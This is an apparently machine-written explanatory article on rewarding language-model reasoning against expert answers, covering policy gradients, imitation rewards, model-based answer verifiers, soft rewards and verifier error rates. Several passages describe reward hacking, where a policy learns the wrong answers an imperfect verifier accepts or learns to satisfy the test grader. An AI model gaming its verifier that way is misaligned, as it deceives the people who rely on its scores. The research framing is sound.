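# Rewarding a model's reasoning for reaching the expert's answer

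## Rewarding the answer and leaving the reasoning free

Large language models acquire much of their skill at reasoning during post-training, the phase that follows the initial training on web text. This phase can use expert solutions, which consist of a question, an expert's written reasoning and the expert's conclusion. Developers can train the model to reason as the expert did, or they can let it reason in any way and reward it for reaching the expert's conclusion. Interest in rewarding the conclusion grew quickly in 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model, R1-Zero, on mathematics and coding problems, rewarding it with a program that checked its final answers. Nobody can write such a program for most questions in medicine, law or economics, and much research since then has looked for a substitute.

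### How a reward changes a model

Write $x$ for the question, $z^*$ for the expert's written reasoning (the reference route) and $y^*$ for the expert's conclusion (the reference answer). The language model in training is the *policy*. Given any stretch of text, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one, and the probability of a longer text is the product of these. Faced with a question, the policy writes a *reasoning trace* $z$, its chain of thought, and then an answer $y$. The probability of the whole attempt therefore splits in two:

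$$\pi_\theta(z, y \mid x) = \pi_\theta(z \mid x)\;\pi_\theta(y \mid x, z)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the policy's weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

A *reward* is a number that the training procedure attaches to an attempt. The usual reward for mathematics, which Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, take as their starting point, depends on the answer alone:

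$$R(y; y^*) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } y \equiv y^* \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The sign $\equiv$ means that two answers have the same meaning, so 8/5 and 1.6 count as the same answer. The trace $z$ does not appear in the formula.

To turn rewards into learning, the procedure needs a rule for changing $\theta$. That rule is the *policy gradient*:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\big[\,R \cdot \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(z, y \mid x)\,\big]$$

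$J$ is the average reward, which training is meant to increase, and the $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over attempts that the policy itself writes. The term after the dot is the direction to move the weights to make a given attempt more probable. The reward sets how far to move, so an attempt that earns 0 changes nothing. An attempt that earns 1 makes both its trace and its answer more probable, even though the reward depends only on the answer.

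In this bare form the rule is noisy and wasteful. If a question is so easy that every attempt earns 1, the procedure pushes all of them up alike. Most current methods therefore have the policy attempt each question several times, say $G$ times, and subtract the average reward of the group, the *group baseline*:

$$A_i = R_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} R_j$$

The difference $A_i$, called the advantage, then replaces $R$ in the gradient. If two of eight attempts are right, the average is 0.25, so each right attempt gets +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. *General-Reasoner* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses an algorithm called GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which also divides by the spread of the rewards, while Zhou and colleagues leave each attempt's own reward out of the average. In every version, the policy learns nothing from a question on which all attempts earn the same reward.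 This hardly matters for easy questions, but for very hard ones it is the main argument for using the expert's reasoning.

### Three ways to match the expert's route

The plainest use of an expert solution is *supervised fine-tuning*: the model learns to reproduce the expert's text, token by token, with no attempts of its own and no reward. If $w_1, \dots, w_T$ are the tokens of the expert's reasoning and conclusion taken together, training minimises

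$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(w_t \mid x, w_{<t})$$

*GFT* (2026) contains a short derivation that rewrites the gradient of this loss as a policy gradient with an implicit reward. The reward is 1 when the policy's output exactly matches the expert's demonstration and 0 otherwise, with a weight of $1/\pi_\theta$ to compensate for how rarely that match occurs. A flawless solution in different words therefore gets the same reward as nonsense. The effect is also visible without the derivation, because the probabilities of all possible outputs sum to one, so any probability the expert's text gains must come from other texts. *RASFT* (2026), which proposes a milder kind of fine-tuning, starts from the objection that the expert's trajectory is only one possible path to the solution.

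A looser kind of imitation scores the policy on how closely its steps resemble the expert's. Deng, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reinforcement Learning*, cut each expert solution into steps. The policy sees the question and the expert's steps so far, writes a private monologue, and then commits to a next step. Its reward is

$$R = \frac{2M}{T}$$

where $T$ is the combined length of the two steps (the policy's and the expert's) and $M$ the total length of the passages that they share. Identical steps score 1 and steps with nothing in common score 0. The monologue goes unscored, so the policy keeps some freedom in how it thinks. It has much less freedom in where it goes, because every step after the first continues from the expert's own earlier steps.

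Rewarding similarity to the expert's steps has a real advantage when a small model fails a hard question on every try, and Deng and colleagues built their experiment around that case. Their explanation is that a reward for the answer is then always zero and provides no gradient, whereas some wrong attempts still resemble the expert's steps more than others. They trained a model of 7 billion parameters on 1,000 difficult questions with solutions by DeepSeek's R1 model (the "expert" in this literature is often a stronger model). On competition mathematics, the untrained model averaged 24.6%. Supervised fine-tuning on the full reasoning lowered the average to 16.6%, and a reward for the final answer alone left it at 24.5%. Step similarity raised it to 27.6% by the paper's own average, although the seven scores in the table average 26.9%. Step similarity followed by answer-only reward did best,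 at 28.3%. The gains are small, and some of the test sets are so short that a single problem shifts the score by more than three points. The drop under supervised fine-tuning is much harder to attribute to chance. The best result came from switching to answer-only reward at the end, which suggests that imitation is useful as a first stage, at least for small models.

Used in that way, imitation is a warm-up that gets the policy to the point where some of its attempts succeed.

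A third approach replaces the fixed measure of similarity with a learned one. In *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025) train a second model, the critic, to tell expert traces from the policy's. The critic outputs $D$, its probability that a trace came from an expert, and the policy's reward is $\log D - \log(1 - D)$. Training alternates between the critic and the policy. A perfect critic outputs $D = p_E/(p_E + p_\theta)$, where $p_E$ and $p_\theta$ are the probabilities that the experts and the policy would write the trace, so the reward reduces to $\log(p_E/p_\theta)$. The reward is therefore negative for a sound argument that the policy is more likely to write than the experts are, whatever its conclusion.

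Fanconi and colleagues wanted a critic that tracks correctness more than style. In a revised form of their method, they count a policy's trace as a good example for the critic whenever its final answer agrees with the expert's. On grade-school word problems, with a model of 3 billion parameters, this raised accuracy from 31% to 56% and the correlation between reward and correctness from 0.18 to 0.47. So the critic of reasoning worked well only once its training included a comparison of final answers. For comparison, they also trained policies by simply rewarding the right answer. This beat both the critic and supervised fine-tuning in all nine combinations of model and dataset. Its lead over the best version of the critic was between one and five points, often within the margin of error. Its lead over supervised fine-tuning ranged from about one point to 19, and was widest on the grade-school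 word problems. In all of these datasets, a program can check the answer.

*Unveiling Fine-Grained Visual Traces* (2026), a study of how to grade reasoning on illustrated science problems, provides some direct evidence that a route score can mark down good solutions. For problems with several valid solutions, the researchers scored the same model output against each of them, and the scores differed substantially. To address this, they supplied several reference solutions per problem. That is feasible for a test set, but a training set would need every acceptable route for every question.

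The method in *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) falls somewhere between the two camps. A critic compares the expert's answer with the policy's and either guesses which is the expert's or declares a tie. It never sees the reasoning, which is therefore left free. The policy is rewarded when its answer passes for the expert's, and agreeing with the expert is only one way to achieve that. The method can therefore train on tasks where agreement has no clear meaning, such as poetry. There, the paper reports a win rate against expert poems 19.1 percentage points higher than that of the best alternative without a verifier.

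### A heart attack by another route

An invented example makes the difference concrete. A 58-year-old man has had crushing chest pain for two hours. The question supplies his electrocardiogram and his blood tests and asks for the diagnosis. The reference answer is "myocardial infarction", and the expert's route is a single sentence: "The electrocardiogram shows ST elevation in leads II, III and aVF, so a coronary artery is blocked." (ST elevation is a raised stretch in the heart's electrical tracing.)

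The policy makes two attempts. In one it writes "Troponin is far above normal and rising, so heart muscle is dying", and answers "heart attack", the everyday name for a myocardial infarction. Troponin is a protein that injured heart muscle releases into the blood. In the other attempt it writes "The electrocardiogram shows ST elevation in leads II, III and aVF, so the sac around the heart is inflamed", and answers "pericarditis", which is wrong.

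The route reward used here is the simplest in the literature and measures word overlap. *Knowledge Graphs are Implicit Reward Models* (2026) includes a trial of it on clinical reasoning. The reward is the number of distinct words shared by the policy's trace and the reference reasoning, divided by the number of distinct words in the two combined, with a penalty for repetition. The troponin trace shares three of 25 words with the expert's sentence ("is", "and" and "so") and scores 0.12. The pericarditis trace shares 13 of 21 and scores 0.62. The table gives each reward and, in brackets, that reward minus the average for the two attempts.

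| Reward | Troponin, "heart attack" | Electrocardiogram, "pericarditis" |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap with the reference route | 0.12 (−0.25) | 0.62 (+0.25) |
| String match with the reference answer | 0 (0) | 0 (0) |
| Match by meaning with the reference answer | 1 (+0.5) | 0 (−0.5) |

The route reward pushes the policy towards the wrong diagnosis, the string match gives it nothing to learn from, and only the match by meaning pushes it towards the right one. Word overlap is a crude measure, and the knowledge-graph researchers found it less effective than their main reward, which checks the reasoning against chains of medical facts. A subtler comparison might give the troponin argument some credit as evidence about the heart. But the expert never mentioned troponin, so any score for resemblance will tend to rank that argument below a paraphrase of the expert's own.

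A drawback of leaving the reasoning free is that every argument that reaches the right conclusion earns the same reward. *DRA-GRPO* (2025) describes this kind of reward as insensitive to structural differences between correct solutions. A policy that simply guessed "heart attack" correctly would also receive the full reward.

### Where rule-based checkers run out

The match by meaning is the only row in the table that a simple program can't compute. In mathematics and coding, a *rule-based checker* works well enough. It compares numbers, simplifies two formulas to see whether they are equal, or runs the code on test cases. In other fields, the same answer can be written in too many ways for such a checker. Ma and colleagues show a physics question with the reference answer "4.9 J" for which a checker rejected "4.9 N·m", although a newton-metre of work is a joule. In another of their examples,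 a checker rejected a line in space written as "4 + 8t, 1 + 2t, 17 − t" where the reference had "x =", "y =" and "z =" in front of the same three expressions.

A programmer could patch each such case by adding a table of units, or a list of synonyms that pairs "heart attack" with "myocardial infarction". But the next answer could be "MI", or "blocked right coronary artery", or "inferior STEMI", which is more specific than the reference and may well deserve credit. Ma and colleagues argue more generally that such rules are hard to adapt to a wide range of disciplines and answer formats.

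Long reference answers are even harder to check with a rule. In *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, Su, Yu and colleagues (2025) collected school mathematics questions whose reference answers average between 34 and 54 words, depending on the level, compared with about one word in GSM8K and MATH, two standard collections of mathematics problems. The longer answers often mix the result with its justification or cover several sub-questions. The paper's college-level questions come from examinations in subjects such as medicine, law and economics, and fewer than half of the multi-subject questions the researchers analysed have the short numerical answers that suit a rule.

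Loosening the rule is not a safe fix. Su and colleagues tried two loose rules as rewards. The first rewards any answer from the policy that contains the reference answer. In one set of runs, it raised accuracy on the school mathematics from 43.4% to 57.2%, so a model can learn a good deal even from a rough rule. The second gives partial credit for shared words, and it lowered accuracy to 41.7%, below the untrained model. In the clinical example, both rules give "heart attack" a zero, while the first would give full marks to "not myocardial infarction but pericarditis".

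When the checker rejects a correct answer, the policy can learn to avoid that answer. Suppose a third attempt at the clinical question ends in "myocardial infarction". Under a string match, only that attempt earns 1, which raises the group average above zero and gives "heart attack" a negative advantage. The policy then learns to avoid a correct diagnosis, and the reasoning that led to it, because of its wording.

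### A judge, or the policy's own probability

Researchers have found two main ways to do without the rules. One is to hand the comparison to another language model, an *answer-equivalence verifier*. It reads the question, the reference answer and the policy's answer, and its verdict becomes the reward:

$$R_{\text{judge}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the verifier finds that } y \text{ agrees with } y^* \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

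In the clinical example, the verifier only has to match "heart attack" with "myocardial infarction" and distinguish it from "pericarditis", which is far easier than diagnosing the patient. However, the verifier is a second model that must run throughout training, and it can be wrong.

The other way needs no second model and does not use the policy's answer at all. Zhou and colleagues let the policy write its reasoning trace, stop it before the answer, and put the expert's answer in that place. The *reference-likelihood reward* is the probability that the policy gives to those words at that point:

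$$R_{\text{likelihood}} = \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x, z)$$

The idea is that good reasoning should make the right answer easier to predict. The words "myocardial infarction" should be more probable after "so heart muscle is dying" than after "so the sac around the heart is inflamed". The troponin trace would then earn the larger reward, even though it doesn't resemble the expert's. But a policy that concludes that heart muscle is dying may be about to write "heart attack", and the probability it gives that phrase doesn't count toward the reward.

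## How a language model judges whether two answers agree

An answer-equivalence verifier avoids that problem by judging the answer the policy wrote. It is usually an ordinary language model with a fixed prompt, sometimes with extra training for the task. The Chinese company Moonshot AI was using one by January 2025, when it published *Kimi k1.5*, the technical report on its model of that name. The reward in that report, $r(x, y, y^*)$, is either 0 or 1. Rules determine the reward where possible. For example, a program has to pass its test cases. For questions with a free-form reference answer, the Kimi team trained a separate model to predict whether the policy's answer matches the reference.

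### What the verifier reads

Su and colleagues print their verifier's prompt in full. It has slots for the question, the reference answer and the last non-empty line of the policy's response. In the clinical example, these would hold the patient's history and test results, "myocardial infarction", and "heart attack". The verifier is asked to decide whether the final answer matches the reference, without judging the diagnosis itself. The prompt allows only YES or NO as output, and an unclear, incomplete or ambiguous response counts as NO.

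The verifier is not given the sentence about troponin. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) also withholds the policy's reasoning from its judge, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, to avoid biasing the verdict. A long, confident argument for pericarditis might lead a judge to accept that answer when it would have rejected the word alone. Leaving out the reasoning also saves computation, since it can be hundreds of times longer than the answer.

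The grading system then has to find the answer in the response. Su and colleagues take the last line, so a policy that states its diagnosis and then adds a closing remark may lose the reward. Ma and colleagues look for an answer in a box or after a phrase such as "the solution is:", and give a reward of −0.5 if they find neither. Alternatively, the verifier can find the answer itself. *Counteraction-Aware Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation for General Capability Recovery with Domain Preservation* (2026) uses a 14-billion-parameter model, for testing and not as a reward, that reads the whole response, copies out the final answer and then decides whether it matches. Its verdicts agreed with the official rule-based extraction on all 100 responses sampled, though these came from two benchmarks whose answers are fairly easy to extract. Such a verifier can find an answer in an unexpected place,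 but it also reads all the reasoning that other designs keep from it.

The verifier's prompt has to include the question because whether two answers agree can depend on what was asked. In *AutoVerifier*, Zhao, Shi and Shi (2026) give the example of 1 + 3.14 and 1 + π. These are different answers when a problem asks for an exact value, but either may be acceptable in an applied problem that expects a rounded π. The question can also supply information that the reference leaves out. One of Ma and colleagues' chemistry questions asks for the partial pressures in a mixture of ethanol and 1-propanol, and the reference is "30.0 torr, 26.3 torr". The policy answered in a full sentence, giving 30.0 torr for ethanol and 26.32 torr for 1-propanol. To accept this, the verifier has to use the question to match each pressure in the reference to a substance, and ignore the extra decimal place.

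### From a verdict to a reward

Let $c$ be the verdict, with 1 for YES and 0 for NO, and let $\pi_\phi$ be the verifier, whose weights $\phi$ are separate from the policy's. The binary reward $R_{\text{judge}}$ is then equal to $c$. The verifier is a language model, however, so before it writes YES or NO it assigns a probability to each. Su and colleagues use these probabilities for a *soft reward*:

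$$r_{\text{soft}} = \begin{cases} \pi_\phi(1 \mid x, y^*, y) & \text{if } c = 1 \\ 1 - \pi_\phi(0 \mid x, y^*, y) & \text{if } c = 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $y$ is the last line of the response. The third case applies when the verifier writes something other than a verdict. The other two cases nearly always give the same number. If YES and NO share all the probability, one minus the probability of NO equals the probability of YES, so the soft reward is the probability of YES whichever verdict the verifier writes.

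Suppose the policy makes three attempts at the clinical question and answers "heart attack", "acute coronary syndrome" and "pericarditis". Acute coronary syndrome is an umbrella term for heart attacks and one related condition, so a strict examiner might reject it and a lenient one might accept it. Suppose also that the verifier gives YES invented probabilities of 0.96, 0.35 and 0.01 respectively, and writes the more probable verdict each time. The figures in brackets are each reward minus the average reward for the three attempts.

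| Answer | Binary reward | Soft reward |
|---|---|---|
| "heart attack" | 1 (+0.67) | 0.96 (+0.52) |
| "acute coronary syndrome" | 0 (−0.33) | 0.35 (−0.09) |
| "pericarditis" | 0 (−0.33) | 0.01 (−0.43) |

The binary reward pushes the policy away from the vague answer as hard as from the wrong one, while the soft reward barely discourages the vague answer. The soft reward of 0.35 for "acute coronary syndrome" is the verifier's confidence that the answers match; it doesn't mean the answer is 35% correct. If the verifier instead drew its verdict at random with these probabilities, the binary reward for this answer would average 0.35 over many draws. So the soft reward can also be seen as the average binary reward, without the randomness of individual draws.

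Soft rewards can favour the expert's wording even when every attempt is right. Suppose the expert wrote "myocardial infarction", and an attempt that uses the same term gets 0.99 while one that says "heart attack" gets 0.96. With binary rewards, both would get the same score and the policy would learn nothing from them. With soft rewards, an algorithm that divides by the spread of rewards within the group, as GRPO does, would make that difference of 0.03 as large as the gap between a right and a wrong answer. Su and colleagues divide by the spread over a whole batch of questions, which keeps such differences small.

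Under GRPO, scoring the two verdicts 1 and 0 produces the same advantages as scoring them 1 and −1, because subtracting the mean and dividing by the spread cancels the difference. Du, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *UloRL*, a method for training on very long responses, prefer 1 and 0 to the 1 and −1 of an earlier system, partly because the average reward then equals the policy's accuracy. Adding a third value does change the advantages. Besides the −0.5 for a missing answer, Ma and colleagues deduct up to 0.5 from a correct answer whose length differs from the reference's. They want to discourage rambling, but the deduction also brings back a little of the surface matching that the verifier was supposed to replace.

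### Su and colleagues' experiments

By Su and colleagues' count, a rule could mark 60.3% of the mathematics questions and 45.4% of the multi-subject questions. They then tested whether language models give consistent verdicts on such questions by comparing Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an open model with 72 billion parameters, with OpenAI's GPT-4o.

Their measure of agreement is *Cohen's kappa*, which corrects for the agreement that two judges would reach by chance:

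$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of answers on which the judges agree, and $p_e$ is the share expected if each judge gave verdicts at random, at its usual rates. Suppose both judges reject 80% of answers. By chance they would agree on $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$, or 68% of answers. If they actually agree on 96%, kappa is $(0.96 - 0.68)/(1 - 0.68)$, or about 0.88. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

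The two models reached an average kappa of 0.864 on the school mathematics questions and 0.881 on the college-level ones. Having the Qwen model judge each answer ten times and taking a majority vote changed neither figure by more than 0.003, so Su and colleagues used a single judgment. These figures show that two capable models read the references in much the same way, but they can't reveal mistakes both models make, because a shared mistake counts as agreement.

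Running a judge with 72 billion parameters throughout training takes a lot of compute. An ordinary 7-billion-parameter model takes less, but on the mathematics data, a policy trained on its verdicts reached 58.8%, against 62.7% with the large judge. Su and colleagues therefore trained a small verifier to copy the large one. They took 20,000 questions from each of their two datasets and had a policy answer each question four times during a reinforcement learning run. The large model judged every answer, and they fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model to predict these 160,000 judgments. Because the policy improved during the run, its answers varied in quality and formatting, which Su and colleagues expected to make the verifier more robust. They left these 40,000 questions out of the later experiments.

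For the main comparison, they trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on 30,000 questions from each dataset using three reinforcement learning algorithms. The table gives test accuracy in percent, and ranges span the three algorithms. The figures for the loose rules on school mathematics include those from the previous section.

| Training | School mathematics | Multi-subject |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.4 | 15.0 |
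| Supervised fine-tuning on the reference answers | 45.7 | 23.1 |
| Rule: response contains the reference | 56.5–58.5 | 24.2–26.3 |
| Rule: share of words in common | 41.7–46.2 | 16.6–21.4 |
| 72B judge, binary reward | 61.6–62.7 | 26.6–30.3 |
| 72B judge, soft reward | 61.2–62.4 | 28.8–30.6 |
| 7B verifier, binary reward | 62.0–63.0 | 27.3–29.1 |
| 7B verifier, soft reward | 61.3–62.9 | 29.0–31.2 |

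With every algorithm, both model judges beat the better of the two rules, by three to six points in mathematics and two to seven on the multi-subject questions. The small verifier did about as well as its teacher model. Supervised fine-tuning did far worse in mathematics, but it had little to learn from, since it used the reference answers without separate reasoning. On the multi-subject questions, it came within about a point of the containment rule's weakest result.

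The evidence for soft rewards is mixed. In mathematics they made no real difference, probably because the verifier's confidence in its verdicts is nearly always high there. On the multi-subject questions, the paper highlights a rise in accuracy from 27.3% to 31.2% with the small verifier under one algorithm. Accuracy rose only from 28.1% to 30.0% under a second algorithm and did not rise under the third. With the 72B judge, the soft reward lowered accuracy under that third algorithm, from 30.3% to 28.8%. Soft rewards seem to help modestly when answers are varied, depending on the rest of the training set-up.

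The gap between the verifier and the rule widened with more training data. Su and colleagues trained policies on 20,000 to 100,000 questions, using binary rewards. With the small verifier, multi-subject accuracy rose steadily from 30.8% to 35.0%. With the containment rule, it fell from 26.2% to 16.9%, barely above the untrained model. In mathematics, the rule worked well up to 60,000 questions, where accuracy reached 63.1%, but accuracy then dropped to 51.7%. They also trained and tested policies on NaturalReasoning and WebInstruct, two question collections the verifier had not been trained for, and on each the verifier gave accuracy about ten points higher than the rule did.

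All these scores call for some caution because Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct graded the tests with the same prompt that was used to produce the rewards. Policies trained on its judgments, or on those of its 7B copy, had in effect been trained to satisfy the test grader, while policies trained on rules had not. The high kappa is some reassurance that GPT-4o would have graded the answers similarly, but training changes how a policy writes, so agreement on one set of answers may not carry over to another.

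Among the untrained models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B scored 26.6% on the school mathematics, far below the small base model's 43.4%, even though it is larger and built for reasoning. Su and colleagues interpret the low scores of strong models as a sign that the questions are hard. For this model, format seems a likelier explanation, because the grader checks only the last line of a response. If so, some of the improvement from training may come from learning to end with the answer.

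### A verifier trained on Gemini's judgments

Ma and colleagues used an even smaller verifier, with 1.5 billion parameters. They considered Google's Gemini 2.0 good enough to judge the answers directly but too expensive to call throughout training. They did use Gemini to build their dataset, and they developed the verifier from that work.

The dataset started with questions and human-written answers from educational websites and forums. Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote eight solutions to each question, and Ma and colleagues dropped the questions where all eight were right or all eight were wrong, which left about 230,000. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model specialised in mathematics, on a large set of Gemini's answers and its judgments of whether each matched the reference answer. This verifier reads the question, the reference answer and the policy's extracted answer, writes a short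 chain of thought, and ends with "true" or "false".

To test how closely the small verifier matches Gemini, the model it was trained to imitate, Ma and colleagues took 50,000 answers that Gemini had accepted. The verifier accepted 78.7% of them, and a rule-based checker accepted 22.2%. The rule-based checker did worst on lists and free text, but it also failed on multiple-choice questions when the policy wrote out the option's text instead of its letter. The verifier's advantage was larger in physics and engineering than in economics, where more of the questions are multiple choice.

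The comparison includes only answers that Gemini accepted, so it measures how often each checker rejects those answers, but not how often either checker accepts a wrong one. A program that always printed "true" would score 100%. Even on this favourable test, the small verifier rejected about one in five of the answers that Gemini, its teacher, had accepted.

### When the answers are complicated objects

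One way to avoid such errors is to train only on answers that are easy to compare. Du and colleagues also use a trained verifier, which can match 27 cm with 0.27 m or "1/2" with "one half", but they first shorten the reference answers and remove questions that have several parts or a very long reference answer, such as a matrix. They also discard a question if several strong models agree with one another but not with the reference, because they assume the reference is wrong.

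Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, train on much of what Du and colleagues discard. Their Principia Collection contains about 249,000 graduate-level problems in mathematics and physics whose answers are equations, inequalities, intervals, sets, matrices or piecewise functions. Multiple choice would make these trivial to mark, but the options reveal too much about the answer. When the researchers removed the options from a set of such problems, OpenAI's o3 fell from 69.1% to 62.9% and the open model Qwen3-235B fell from 69.3% to 55.6%. Multiple choice was also worse for training. A small model trained on multiple-choice problems averaged 25.2% over eight test sets, while one trained on the same subjects with mathematical objects as answers averaged 31.8%.

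Rules work poorly for comparing these objects. The researchers show that math-verify, a widely used open-source checker, rejected "−4in" because the reference had "−4ni". In another case, the policy's infinite product was correct but used $m$ for the index where the reference used $n$.

To compare verifiers, Aggarwal and colleagues collected 200 answers on which math-verify and o3 disagreed, half accepted only by math-verify and half only by o3. Two people labelled each answer, and the researchers kept the 168 on which they agreed. On these, o3 was right 94% of the time and math-verify the other 6%. Because the sample contains only disagreements, these figures don't measure how often either checker errs on ordinary answers. Ma and colleagues' verifier agreed with the human labels in 83% of the same cases, and GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI with no special training as a verifier,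 in 95%.

The researchers then trained a 4-billion-parameter policy with each of three verifiers on two datasets, the Principia Collection and DeepScaleR. DeepScaleR is a set of competition problems that mostly have short numerical answers. The untrained policy averaged 13.3% over the eight test sets. The table gives the averages after training.

| Verifier | DeepScaleR | Principia Collection |
|---|---|---|
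| math-verify (rules) | 28.7 | 16.3 |
| Ma and colleagues' verifier (1.5B) | 29.9 | 9.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 30.5 | 31.8 |

The choice of verifier hardly matters when answers are numerical, but it determines whether training works when they are complicated. The policy trained on the small verifier's verdicts ended up worse than it began, even on problems with simple answers. Its score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, fell from 12.5% to 0.4%. The small verifier agreed with people in 83% of disputed cases, yet it did more harm than the rule-based checker, which agreed in 6%. The kind of mistake may matter more than the number. The rules often reject correct answers, which wastes attempts. But about one in six of the answers that the small verifier accepted in the disputed cases was wrong, and a policy can learn to produce the kind of wrong answers that a verifier accepts.

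GPT-OSS-120B may also have succeeded partly because it wrote the problems and reference answers in the Principia Collection, so it was matching answers against references in its own style. A verifier would not have that advantage with an expert's references.

Building those references also exposed a general weakness of model judges. GPT-OSS-120B wrote eight answers to each problem, and the researchers wanted the one that most of them agreed on. Counting the votes required a verifier, since equivalent answers could be written quite differently. When the researchers compared the answers in pairs, the verifier sometimes matched a first answer with a second and the second with a third, but not the first with the third, which is impossible if the answers are mathematically equivalent. The researchers revised pairs whose verdicts conflicted too often with the rest, and kept a problem only if at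 least five of the eight answers ended up in one group. In reinforcement learning, the verifier compares each attempt only with the reference, so such contradictions would go unnoticed.

### Reasoning, specialisation and rules

Designers of verifiers disagree about whether the model should reason before it gives a verdict. Su and colleagues' verifier answers at once, while Ma and colleagues' writes out its reasoning first. *CoSineVerifier* (2025) describes a model for scientific questions that alternates between reasoning and calls to outside tools that can do calculations or convert units before giving a verdict. Su and colleagues acknowledge that written reasoning has helped in earlier work, including Kimi k1.5, but leave open how much of it a verifier needs to compare two conclusions in the same language. Matching "heart attack" with "myocardial infarction" takes hardly any reasoning,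 but checking whether two differently arranged formulas are equivalent may take several lines of algebra.

Having the verifier reason before each verdict adds a lot of computation, because it has to judge every attempt. In Aggarwal and colleagues' main runs, a typical training step consisted of 32 attempts at each of 256 questions, which required more than 8,000 verdicts per step and around eight million in a full run. Reasoning is also a poor fit for the soft reward. If the verifier answers immediately, the probability of its first word reflects its uncertainty, but if it reasons first, it will probably give its conclusion a probability close to 1, even when the reasoning is weak.

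The evidence on whether verifiers benefit from special training is mixed. On Aggarwal and colleagues' disputed cases, Qwen3-4B, a small general-purpose model, agreed with the human labels 92.3% of the time. CompassVerifier, a specialised model eight times its size, agreed 91.7% of the time, and CompassVerifier's 3-billion-parameter version 81.6%. Aggarwal and colleagues conclude that a general model is the better choice for their data. But Zhao and colleagues list results for four other verification benchmarks, and on the three where both models have scores, a 4-billion-parameter CoSineVerifier with tools beats GPT-5.4-Mini, a general model from OpenAI, by 0.3 to 2.9 points. Neither comparison separates the effect of specialised training from the strength of the underlying model or, in CoSineVerifier's case, from the tools.

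The last design uses a language model only when the rules can't decide. Kimi k1.5 uses rules for some types of question and a reward model for others, whereas Zhao and colleagues make the choice separately for each answer. Their system has a library of small programs, each written for one kind of comparison, such as units or intervals. The programs run in a fixed order, and each can return "correct", "incorrect" or "abstain". The system accepts the first definite verdict. If every program abstains, a language model decides.

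It is hard to write rules that abstain when they should. Zhao and colleagues start with their verifier's mistakes on 5,000 labelled examples. They group recurring mistakes and draft a rule for each group, with examples the rule should settle and similar-looking ones it should leave alone. They add a rule to the library only if it causes no new errors when they rerun all 5,000 examples. If a lesson requires judgment and can't be turned into a safe program, they add it to the language model's prompt as advice.

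The system averaged 93.1% accuracy on the four benchmarks, compared with 91.3% for the same language model with the improved prompt but no programs. The programs also cut calls to the model by about a third, which could matter more than the gain in accuracy in a training run with millions of verdicts. However, Zhao and colleagues tested the system only for grading fixed answers, and a policy in training would keep producing answers unlike those in the 5,000 examples.

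## When the judging model is wrong

The answers a verifier judges change during training, partly in response to its mistakes. It can reward a wrong answer (a *false positive*), such as "pericarditis" in the clinical example, or reject a right one (a *false negative*), such as "heart attack" under a string match. The harm these mistakes do depends partly on how often they occur, but even more on whether the policy can learn to cause them.

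### Random errors weaken the signal

Let $r^*$ be the reward that a faultless verifier would give an answer, and $r$ the reward that the actual verifier gives. The *false positive rate* is the share of wrong answers that the verifier rewards, and the *false negative rate* is the share of right answers that it refuses:

$$\rho^+ = P(r = 1 \mid r^* = 0), \qquad \rho^- = P(r = 0 \mid r^* = 1)$$

Subtracting both from one gives a single measure of quality, known as Youden's index:

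$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$$

A verifier that makes no errors has a $J$ of 1. A verifier that rewards right and wrong answers equally often has a $J$ of 0, and one that rewards wrong answers more often than right ones has a negative $J$.

Suppose that the errors are random, meaning that the chance of an error depends only on whether the answer is right, and not on the question or the wording. A right answer then earns $1 - \rho^-$ on average, and a wrong one earns $\rho^+$. The difference between them is $J$, so both cases fit one formula:

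$$\mathbb{E}[r \mid r^*] = \rho^+ + J\,r^*$$

Now take a group of attempts at one question, of which a share $p$ are right. The average reward of the group is, in expectation, $\rho^+ + Jp$. Subtracting this baseline from the expected reward of each attempt gives

$$\text{right: } (\rho^+ + J) - (\rho^+ + Jp) = J(1-p), \qquad \text{wrong: } \rho^+ - (\rho^+ + Jp) = -Jp$$

With a perfect verifier, the same two advantages would be $1-p$ and $-p$. The baseline removes $\rho^+$ and leaves the correct learning signal multiplied by $J$.

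*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, gives error rates for two verifiers on MATH-500, a standard set of mathematics problems. The rates come from *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025). The rule-based verifier rewarded no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of right ones, so its $J$ is 0.896. The model verifier rewarded 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones, so its $J$ is 0.502. The table applies these rates to a group of eight attempts, two of them right. It gives the average reward for each kind of attempt and, in brackets, the average advantage.

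| Verifier | $J$ | Right attempt | Wrong attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faultless | 1 | 1 (+0.75) | 0 (−0.25) |
| Rule-based checker | 0.896 | 0.90 (+0.67) | 0 (−0.22) |
| Model verifier | 0.502 | 0.84 (+0.38) | 0.34 (−0.13) |

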